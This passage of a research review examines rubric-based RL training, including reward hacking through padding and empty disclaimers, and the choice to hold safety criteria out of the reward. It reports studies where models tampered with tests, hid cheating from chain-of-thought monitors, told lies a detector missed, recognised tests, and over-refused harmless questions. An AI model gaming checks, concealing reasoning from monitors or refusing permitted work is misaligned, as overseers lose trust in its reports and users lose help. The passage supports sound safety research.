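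Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubric. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

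$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token with the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same quantity without it. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the outside judges' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifier's score kept rising until about the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. A developer could use the gap to choose a stopping point, but not to find out whether the rubric is good, because the gap would close just as well on the landlord's rubric for a frightening letter.

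### Full marks for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the final version of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they rated the answers without rubrics. The table gives their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

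| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 percent to errors or unwanted content. The facts that belong in an answer are easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the policy's share of wanted content supplied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones.

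The judges preferred the original model partly because their instructions told them to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with different instructions might have penalised the extra length less, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating was 0.24 points below the original's, compared with 1.02 points on the main test.

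*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison without rubrics in four subjects, using two other judges. The paper reports that in medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66 percent of pairs and the other in 94 percent. In writing and dialogue, both preferred the trained model. In science, one judge chose the untrained model in 90 percent of pairs and the other in 1 percent. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore fairly strong for medicine, but in science it depends on the judge.

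### Disclaimers and safety criteria

Safety criteria carried 8.4 percent of the weight in the medical rubrics. A typical one was that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action." Mahmoud and colleagues found that the policy met 25.6 percent of these criteria before training and 60.4 percent afterwards, the largest rise of any category. Yet the safety rating in the table fell slightly. On HealthBench, the share of safety criteria met rose from 45 to 56 percent, while the safety rating barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.14.

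This is unlikely to be verifier error, because the figures come from the outside judges, who found the disclaimers in the answers. In their survey, Shan and Shao use the case to show that a policy can meet a safety criterion by adding standard wording, without judging what is dangerous for the particular user. They take the figures from Mahmoud and colleagues, so the survey adds an interpretation but no new evidence. Nobody checked whether the advice in each answer suited the question.

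The original model's safety rating was also fairly high, which left limited room for improvement. Disclaimers might do more good on riskier questions. Still, a developer who measured safety by this criterion would have reported that it had more than doubled, while judges who looked at the whole answer saw no improvement.

However, compliance with criteria that forbid something, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", fell from 59.4 to 53.0 percent. Many safety criteria, such as a rule against deleting other people's files, have this form. But the prohibitions in these rubrics had only 5 percent of the weight and were mostly about accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that a prohibition with a large penalty would fail.

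In Shen's experiment, described earlier, a penalty did make the agent stay within its permissions. Software detected violations from a complete log of the agent's requests, which an agent can't easily fake. A policy can easily add a sentence about seeing a doctor, however, so safety criteria that depend on recorded actions should hold up better under training than criteria that depend on wording.

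Training on a safety criterion can also push the policy too far. Shan and Shao recount that too much training with Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that trains a model against a fixed list of written principles, produced standard phrases and overly harsh answers. The wording of the harmlessness principle did not change, but the policy came to refuse any request that seemed sensitive. This case concerns safety directly, while most of the other results in this section measure answer quality.

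### Scoring a different part of the rubric at each step

The simplest remedy is to vary which criteria are rewarded. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out part of each rubric at every training step. (A different group developed Rubric Armor.) All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra verifier calls, and the policy is always tested on the full rubric.

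Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step is meant to keep a policy from relying on a trick that satisfies only one of them. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well organized" on every prompt, training with the full rubric reinforces it at every step. With half the criteria missing, it goes unrewarded on about half of the steps. An answer that is better in many respects still scores well whichever criteria remain.

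Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers on two benchmarks whose prompts did not appear in training. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest Qwen3 model, in percent. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
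|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, since even the model trained without dropout scored 67.5 there. So dropout is most useful to a developer who can't identify the peak or has other reasons to continue training.

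The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they repeated the run that trained the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the model without dropout. The second averaged 23.1, which is no gain. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from a single run.

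Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and dropout removes each with probability 0.5, it removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time. In a second version, Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a whole, which removes the shared requirement about half the time. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report. For the model with repeated runs, however, dropping criteria individually scored higher in the earlier pair.

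None of these tests concerned safety, and dropout could weaken a safety criterion. In the shared-server example, careful runs finish late and reckless runs delete a colleague's files to finish on time. If half of a group's rollouts are careful, half are reckless, and a gate gives the reckless ones zero, the careful runs have an advantage of +1 and the reckless runs −1. If dropout removes only the safety criterion, the reckless runs score higher and the advantages swap. If this happens on half the steps, the updates roughly cancel and the policy learns little about the violation. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must never be dropped, but they did not test this. The exempted criteria would again be fixed targets, as vulnerable to empty disclaimers as they were without dropout.

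All these studies also depend on a stronger model to decide which credit the answer deserved, and that model can be wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, CHERRL (Wang and colleagues, 2026) plants biases in the verifier, so the experimenters know where it is wrong, and then tries to detect when the policy starts to exploit them. But a method that detects planted biases could still miss a verifier's natural ones, which may be more complex.

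### Changing how criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the main fault to the weighted sum. To test this, the paper scores each medical policy on *coverage*, which uses HealthBench criteria of the kind that training rewards, and on *appropriateness*, which uses separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. One of the appropriateness criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. An unclear referral could endanger a patient, so this criterion is the closest any of the remedies comes to a safety test, although it does not involve harmful requests.

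The main experiments train Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. With the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

The reward had this weakness before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. Naming another medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run the same test on a safety criterion by deleting a vital warning from good answers. If the reward hardly changes, training is unlikely to preserve the warning.

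The paper calls its all-or-nothing grouping of criteria ProRubric. Each rubric has two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. Each group has a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The table compares the results of ProRubric with those of other changes to the reward, with results averaged over three training runs.

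| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by almost 9 points, so summing them accounts for part of the damage. Making answers 42 percent shorter hardly helped. But ProRubric did no better than having the verifier give one overall score, a simpler method Gunjal and colleagues had tried a year earlier.

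ProRubric recovered only about two fifths of the loss and left the policy 17 points below the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that omit important faults, which could explain much of the remaining loss. Credit also still adds up across groups of criteria, so the policy can gain by adding material. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

Stopping early would not have avoided the damage here. In a separate set of runs with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Yang and colleagues' scores declined much later, but their benchmark also rewards coverage, which kept rising in this study while appropriateness fell. One measure can therefore peak well after another has dropped.

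Supervised training on answers supplied with the same rubric data, with no training on the reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, the highest of any policy, and coverage to about the same level as ProRubric. The prompts and rubrics were therefore not harmful in themselves. However, supervised training lowered accuracy on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5 percent, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

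### Repairing the rubric as the policy learns

A fixed rubric can only forbid the tricks its writer thought of. *CARE*, whose gate was described above, changes the rubric during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses the rubric to write a reference answer for each prompt, and two other models check the answer. At every step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring rollout with this reference, because an answer that exploits the rubric is likely to be among the top scorers.

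If the judge finds that the rollout meets a criterion only superficially, CARE rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick, which the gate then enforces. If the judge finds no trick, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the rollout and the reference and turns that into a sharper criterion. The difference can favour either answer, so the policy doesn't have to imitate the reference.

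The CARE paper compares training methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using about 9,000 real user requests. It reports that only CARE's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers kept improving throughout 300 training steps, and that CARE led on three benchmarks of chat quality and instruction following. The win-rate test favours CARE because GPT-4.1 answers written in the same way also guided its training. The paper did not measure safety.

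For a safety criterion, comparing a rollout with a reference answer could expose an empty disclaimer. If the reference explains which symptoms need urgent care and the rollout only says to consult a professional, the judge can identify what is missing. The comparison won't reveal the gap if the reference has it too. The judge may also mistake a legitimate difference for a trick, and a rule based on that mistake would give good answers a score of zero.

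The method also assumes that the original rubric asks for something acceptable. GPT-4.1 might refuse to write the landlord's letter, but a refusal doesn't meet the rubric, so it would probably fail the check on reference answers. Any reference answer that passed would be an effective threatening letter, and comparing the policy's rollouts with it would teach the policy to write better threats.

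## The argument for keeping some safety criteria out of the reward

Once the reward includes "advises the user to see a doctor", the policy gives that advice whether or not the rest of its answer is safe, so the developer learns little from checking for it. To avoid this, the developer can leave some safety criteria out of the reward and use this *held-out safety rubric* only to examine the trained policy. Because these criteria never affected the reward, they should still separate safe policies from unsafe ones about as well as they did before training.

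This argument can fail in two ways. First, rewarding a criterion sometimes makes the policy safer, as Shen's penalty for exceeding permissions did, and a developer who keeps the criterion out of the reward gives up that benefit. Second, a held-out criterion can still lose its value as evidence if it closely resembles the rewarded ones. A little probability makes these effects easier to weigh.

### Rejecting finished models

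The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an example that the researcher Matt MacDermott gave in 2025. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that behaves as intended even when nobody is checking. Only 10 percent of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer trains models without using the test, then tests each finished model and discards those that fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Since 18 in 100 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get a model that passes.

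Now suppose the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, which makes the test easy to get around. Training can then make that small change, so nearly every model passes and the chance of alignment stays at about 10 percent. This figure is a judgement about what training would do, unlike the 50 percent, which follows from the arithmetic.

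Rejecting models that fail a safety test and training on the test's results both favour models that pass. Rejection selects among a handful of finished models that the test did not shape, so they would exploit flaws in the test only by luck. Training uses the results to change the model thousands of times, so it can produce a model that exploits those flaws.

MacDermott concedes that the real numbers could be much worse. If 1 percent of the ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

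The example also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a developer's ideas share data, methods and assumptions, so they tend to fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that either a fifth of the ideas work or none do. On average, 10 percent of the ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first run still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But five failures in a row make it more likely that none of the ideas work, so a model that passes on the sixth run has only about a 34 percent chance of being aligned.

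For rubric training, the "ideas" might be different prompt collections, criterion weights or kinds of earlier safety training. Repeating the run is affordable for a small model that trains in a few hours, but a frontier developer could rarely pay for five or six full runs to get one that passes.

### How training on the test could pay

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

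The odds that a model is aligned, given that it passed the test, are the base odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how well the test distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, the base odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

One reply to MacDermott is that this rule holds however a model is trained, and that training on the test changes both factors. Misaligned models become more likely to pass the test, so the ratio falls. But if the reward also moves some models towards real alignment, the base odds rise.

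Suppose training on the test cuts the ratio from 9 to 2 but raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 40 percent. The odds that a model is aligned are then 2 to 3 before the test and 4 to 3 after a pass, which is a 57 percent chance. This is better than the 50 percent chance from using the test only to reject models. If the share rises only to 20 percent, the chance after a pass is 33 percent, and the developer would have done better to keep the test out of training. With a ratio of 2, training on the test is better only if it raises the share of aligned models above one third. If training makes the test useless, so that the ratio is 1, the share must rise above one half.

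These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real training method, but they show that a test can become less informative while the models that pass it become safer on average.

Timing may also matter, because a weak model early in training may be unable to fool a test that it could easily fool later. If a model's dispositions settle early, rewarding the test at that stage could raise the base rate with little downside. For the same reason, a test that works well on early checkpoints could fail on the finished model, even if the developer never trained on it.

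### Rewarding some criteria and reserving others

The developer can reward some of a rubric's criteria and hold out the rest. In the shared-server example, the reward might penalize deleting other people's files without permission, while the developer uses the held-out criteria to check whether the agent changed anyone's access rights and whether it accurately reported what it deleted.

Suppose training on the rewarded criteria raises the share of aligned models to 40 percent, and aligned models are 5 times as likely as misaligned ones to pass the reserved criteria. A model that passes then has a 77 percent chance of being aligned. But if the reserved criteria mostly miss the same failures as the rewarded ones, aligned models might be only 1.5 times as likely to pass, and the chance would fall to 50 percent.

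The table compares these cases. It assumes that 90 percent of aligned models pass, except in the second row, where every model does.

| Use of the safety test | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned after a pass | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved entirely | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Rewarded, and becomes useless | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Rewarded, small gain in alignment | 20% | 2 | 33% | 1.9 |
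| Rewarded, large gain in alignment | 40% | 2 | 57% | 1.6 |
| Split, different blind spots | 40% | 5 | 77% | 2.1 |
| Split, shared blind spots | 40% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.4 |

The split rows optimistically assume that rewarding half the criteria produces as much alignment as rewarding all of them. With a reserved ratio of 5, though, splitting still beats the 57 percent from rewarding every criterion if rewarding half of them makes more than about 21 percent of models aligned.

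The reserved criteria help only if the developer acts on a failure. A developer with a fixed release date and money for one run might release the policy whatever the check found. The policy's chance of being aligned is then the base rate, and the developer would do best to reward every criterion that raises that rate.

The likelihood ratio of the reserved criteria matters most. It can fall if a developer uses the same verifier for the reserved and rewarded criteria, because that verifier may accept an agent's unsupported claim of permission in either set. Switching to a stronger verifier might not make the errors independent, because the weak and strong verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made nearly the same mix of mistakes.

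Training can also affect a signal that the reward never includes. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training only the answers to look safe could make the reasoning look safe too, while bad behaviour continued. One cause was generalization, since a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also produce safe-looking reasoning. The same could happen between two safety criteria. A policy rewarded for a cautious tone about medicines might adopt that tone on questions about chemicals, and a reserved criterion that responds to tone would then score it as safe. The reserved score would also rise if the policy had become more careful in general, so the score alone can't distinguish the two.

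The ratio may also be worse for the models that matter most, those that become misaligned despite the developer's precautions. A developer usually estimates a test's ratio on models it has deliberately made misaligned. A model that became misaligned despite precautions has already got past one set of safeguards and may be more likely to get past the next. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticizes the alignment assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for not acknowledging that success at alignment and success at testing for it may depend on each other. If the model were misaligned at the end of training, assessments of it would probably be less reliable than other evidence suggests.

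Holding criteria out of the reward doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of test scenarios grew during training and influenced some of its behaviour. When researchers suppressed that recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors.

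Finally, reserved material can enter the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an incident in which OpenAI gave its graders reasoning that it meant to leave ungraded. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood imagines that the model revealed misaligned goals in one in a thousand of those, about 15 rollouts per million overall, and that the grader penalized only those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goals without any change in a general measure of its reasoning's readability. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely. Similarly, if a held-out rubric leaks into the reward, an unchanged average score doesn't prove that the leak did no harm.

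### Disagreement over training on detectors

Researchers have mostly debated this trade-off for monitors that read a model's *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering, and for detectors that read its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text.

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that a developer may train on a model's final output but never on the technique used to find out how the model produced it, because the model would learn to defeat that technique. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends more mildly that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train the chain of thought to "look nice". Both rules allow training on the final output, which is what a rubric normally grades, so neither settles which rubric criteria to keep out of the reward.

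*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes John Wentworth as also objecting to training against detectors of bad output. Such training fixes some problems, but it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. On this view, no safety criteria belong in the reward. That seems too strong for rubric training, because a task reward without safety criteria can openly favour violations.

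*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues the opposite. He says that all alignment training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that there is no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals. He considers it an empirical question which proxies survive training. Internal signals might even specify some goals better than outputs do, for example by showing whether a model behaved well only because it knew that someone was watching.

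Bronson Schoen replies that what matters is having a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still examine the internals. A developer who trains on the internals and then sees no more bad behaviour may have taught the model to hide it there too. Schoen also thinks developers should show that a useful technique doesn't cause concealment before they adopt it, whereas they now tend to use it until someone proves that it does.

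Nanda answers that "held-out detector" covers many different tools, so if training defeats one kind, another may still work. He is less worried about training against a fixed detector, because the developer can probably build a new one afterwards. He would worry more if the developer retrained the detector every hundred steps and trained against each version, since the model might end up with internals that no such detector can read. Applied to rubrics, this suggests that methods like *CARE*, which rewrite criteria whenever the policy exploits them, could make a wider range of possible checks ineffective than a fixed rubric would.

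Schoen's account also raises an objection to holding out rubric criteria. A developer could instead reward every written safety criterion and use the chain of thought, internal detectors and human testers as the independent check. These differ more from the rewarded criteria than held-out criteria would, so they may share fewer of the same blind spots. But their results are harder to interpret and don't directly show, for example, whether an agent exceeded its permissions. A customer of a training service may also have no access to the model's internals.

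The post tentatively favours training on some proxies, perhaps many, and keeping others for evaluation. The reasoning is that if the training signals are varied enough, honest behaviour might be easier to learn than behaviour that fools all of them. In the comments, its author says it might be worth accepting checks that are more correlated with training if this lets the developer train out more bad behaviour. In the terms used above, this would mean accepting a lower likelihood ratio in return for a higher base rate. A commenter objects that without a held-out measure, the developer can't find out whether the base rate rose.

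### What decided between honesty and concealment

Experiments on this question have used detectors of reasoning or deception, not rubrics. The best known is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. They first showed why the chain of thought is worth protecting. During a frontier model's training, a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95 percent of cases of two widespread kinds of cheating on coding tasks, while a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60 percent.

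The researchers then trained a weaker agent on coding tasks where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. Software detected the tampering without relying on the agent's chain of thought, so they knew how often it cheated. One version of the reward required only that the code pass its tests, while the other also required that a monitor find nothing suspicious in the chain of thought.

The monitored agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor had caught nearly all the ordinary agent's cheating, but it caught almost none of the monitored agent's. In terms of Bayes' rule, the base rate had improved, but the test had become nearly worthless. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) emphasizes the concealment and says that penalizing bad thoughts doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

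Baker and colleagues also compared an agent trained on the monitor with an ordinary agent, for which they used the monitor only to reject solutions. Each agent could write up to 32 solutions to a task until the monitor accepted one. This applies MacDermott's distinction to single answers instead of whole models. Early in training, the agent trained on the monitor produced more genuine solutions without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted solutions began to include much more cheating, while the ordinary agent's rate stayed low.

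Rejecting solutions also had a drawback here, because by the middle of training the ordinary agent often failed in 32 attempts to produce one that the monitor would accept. In those cases the developer would have had no usable answer, but would at least have known that the agent was cheating.

The agent could conceal its cheating more easily because the monitor read only its reasoning, not its actions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Josh Levy, a commenter cited in the 2026 post, suggests that honest work might have been the easier course if the monitor had read both. Still, *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the concealment with open models in two test environments, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's private systems.

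In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found conditions under which training on a detector worked. They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer a question truthfully or contradict information it had been given. They trained a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. In these labels, a truthful answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to score a small Llama model's answers during GRPO training.

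If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a policy that lies at random earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

Random lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70 percent, it would earn an average of −0.1. Yet when the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, the trained policies lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies it missed, so its average accuracy before training greatly overstated the protection it gave.

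With a better detector, the policies stayed mostly honest. A policy lied in 8 percent of its answers when trained against a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, and in 93 percent when the detector caught 57 percent. With detection at around 70 percent, a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that larger models might learn to exploit a detector from fewer examples, and they doubt that such strong penalties are practical for frontier models.

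Direct preference optimization, which trains on existing pairs of answers, kept the lying rate below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. The policy wasn't trained on scores for its own answers, so it had less opportunity to learn which lies the detector missed. Most rubric training uses GRPO, which provides that opportunity by scoring the policy's own answers to every prompt.

This experiment resembles rubric grading more than its use of activations suggests. When Cundy and Gleave tested the trained policies, they ran the policies' answers through the original model and applied the detector to that model's activations. The detector therefore scored finished text and did not change with the policy, much like a rubric's verifier. Nobody knows how accurate a verifier would need to be to produce the same result, and the threshold would probably differ for each criterion.

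The detector's scores were still partly informative after training. Many lies from the deceptive policy scored just below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. A rewarded safety criterion might likewise remain informative after training if the verifier gives graded scores, but Cundy and Gleave still recommend additional held-out monitoring. Their own study relied on a separate model, which agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time, to identify the lies that the detector missed.

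The 2026 post summarizes three further studies. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, also from FAR.AI, models training against deception detectors learned by themselves to cheat on coding tasks. Some hid the cheating in their activations and others in what they wrote. Combining strong penalties for drift and for detection produced honest policies. In another study, Anthropic trained a Claude model to put hidden flaws in code. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past a monitor of either its output or its reasoning, but couldn't when it trained against both.

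Kaufmann and colleagues sort rewards by whether the part that grades reasoning conflicts with the part that grades results, agrees with it, or is unrelated to it. Training on conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor, though these rewards were also hard to optimize. The researchers predicted no such damage when the two parts were unrelated, and more useful reasoning when they agreed.

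If this carries over to rubrics, a safety criterion is most likely to lose its value when it conflicts with the task. An agent can meet "Lists the files it removed" with almost no effort, so faking it would gain little reward. Meeting "Does not delete other people's files" can make the agent miss its time limit. But Shen's results show that leaving such conflicting criteria out of the reward also does the most damage, so a developer can't simply reward the easy criteria and hold out the difficult ones. Each important kind of harm needs some criteria in the reward and different ones held out, preferably graded from different evidence.

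### Held-out measures in rubric training

No published experiment appears to compare holding a safety rubric out of rubric-based training with rewarding the same criteria. Rewarding them is itself new, and in June 2026 Loye and colleagues, who developed the RUBAS reward, described the use of rubric rewards for agent safety as underexplored.

The appropriateness criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are the closest thing to a held-out rubric, and they exposed damage that the rewarded criteria hid. But most of these criteria concern the quality of medical answers, and the paper didn't test what would have happened if training had rewarded them.

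*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies something closer to safety, but with reward models rather than rubrics. It reports on policies that were trained to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, then scored again by held-out reward models. When harmlessness had a high weight, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, while the held-out one penalized them. This disagreement didn't arise on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusal was correct. A held-out safety rubric should therefore be applied to harmless prompts too, or it could pass a policy that has only learned to refuse.

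The harm ratings in the simulated-user experiments described earlier were also a held-out measure, since they never affected training. Eshuijs and colleagues use them to measure changes during training rather than absolute levels of harm, because the rating model gave some harmful answers lower harm ratings than people did. MacDermott's procedure needs a pass mark, which depends on absolute scores, so a judge that measures changes accurately could still accept the wrong policies.

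Safety criteria held out of the reward can be built the same way as those used in it. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics should share methods and good data, but that neither can replace the other. It warns that merging them completely would leave everyone optimizing for whatever a few benchmarks measure. By this reasoning, the same experts could write both sets of safety criteria, provided that the held-out set stays out of training.

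Researchers could test this directly with small models by training several dozen policies on tasks like Shen's, where software records every violation. Some policies would train on all the safety criteria, some on a random half and some on none. None of the rewards would use the violation logs, so researchers could use the logs to estimate both quantities in Bayes' rule, which are how many policies in each group stayed within their permissions and how much more often those policies passed the reserved criteria than the others did. If the policies trained on every criterion committed the fewest violations, and results on the reserved half did not help identify which policies committed violations, then reserving criteria would have reduced safety without providing useful information.

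## Running a held-out safety check

A developer who keeps a safety rubric out of the reward can still end up training on it, for example by testing twenty checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) on the rubric and releasing the one that scores best. To avoid this, the developer has to decide before training what to hold out, who may see it and how often to use it.

### What to hold out

If the reward includes criteria about warning users against dangerous combinations of medicines, the developer can hold out prompts, the verifier, some of the criteria, or a whole category of harm.

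| Held out | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same criteria, applied to new questions about medicines | The policy learned to answer the training prompts safely but not similar ones |
| Verifier | The same criteria, graded by a pharmacist | The policy earned credit it didn't deserve |
| Criteria | "Asks what else the user takes before suggesting a dose" | The policy learned the rewarded items without becoming more careful |
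| Category of harm | Questions about mixing household chemicals | Caution about medicines doesn't carry over to other dangers |

New prompts are the easiest to hold out but reveal the fewest problems. A policy that ends every answer with an empty disclaimer will also do so on new prompts. A new verifier applying the same criterion will accept the disclaimer because it is present, so only a new criterion can expose the problem.

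Grading the same answers in several ways helps to distinguish verifier errors from gaps in the rubric, which need different fixes. Suppose the training verifier finds failures in 1 percent of answers to new prompts, while a pharmacist finds failures in 5 percent using the same criteria and 14 percent using the reserved criteria. The increase from 1 to 5 percent points to verifier errors, and the increase from 5 to 14 percent points to gaps in the rubric.

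Holding out a whole category is the strictest test of generalization, but it leaves the policy with no training against that harm in that run. It makes sense when earlier safety training already covers the harm well, or when the run is experimental and the developer won't release the resulting model.

The check can also use evidence that the reward doesn't depend on, such as a log of an agent's actions or its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning may contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that the reward discourages it from showing in its answers.

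### Setting up the check

If "recommends seeing a doctor" is in the reward and "suggests professional advice" is in the reserved set, training will raise scores on both criteria. The developer can avoid this by grouping similar criteria, as one version of Rubric Dropout does, and assigning whole groups at random to one set or the other. Every serious kind of harm should have groups in both sets. If one model writes all the criteria from the same prompt, both sets will probably omit the same things, so experts or reports of past incidents are better sources for the reserved set.

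Random assignment also makes the two sets of criteria comparable. Suppose the policy meets 60 percent of the criteria in each set before training, and afterwards meets 90 percent of the rewarded set and 62 percent of the reserved set. The policy has then probably learned the rewarded criteria and little else.

The people who choose the training prompts, weights and checkpoints shouldn't see the reserved criteria, the test prompts or the policy's answers to them. A separate team can run the check and report only whether the policy passed. This material should also be kept from the models that write rubrics and grade rollouts, because a rubric generator with the reserved criteria in its instructions could copy them into the reward.

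A simple schedule is to test the policy before training as a baseline, halfway through to catch a run that is going badly, and again at the end. The final test needs both harmful and harmless prompts that nobody has used before. For each test, the team records which policy and prompts it used, who saw the result and what changed afterwards. This record matters because a pass is weaker evidence when the developer has tried many policies.

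The developer also needs to set the pass mark and the response to a failure before anyone has a release date to protect. OpenAI has a preset response for live monitoring. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company immediately halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

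### What a clean result means

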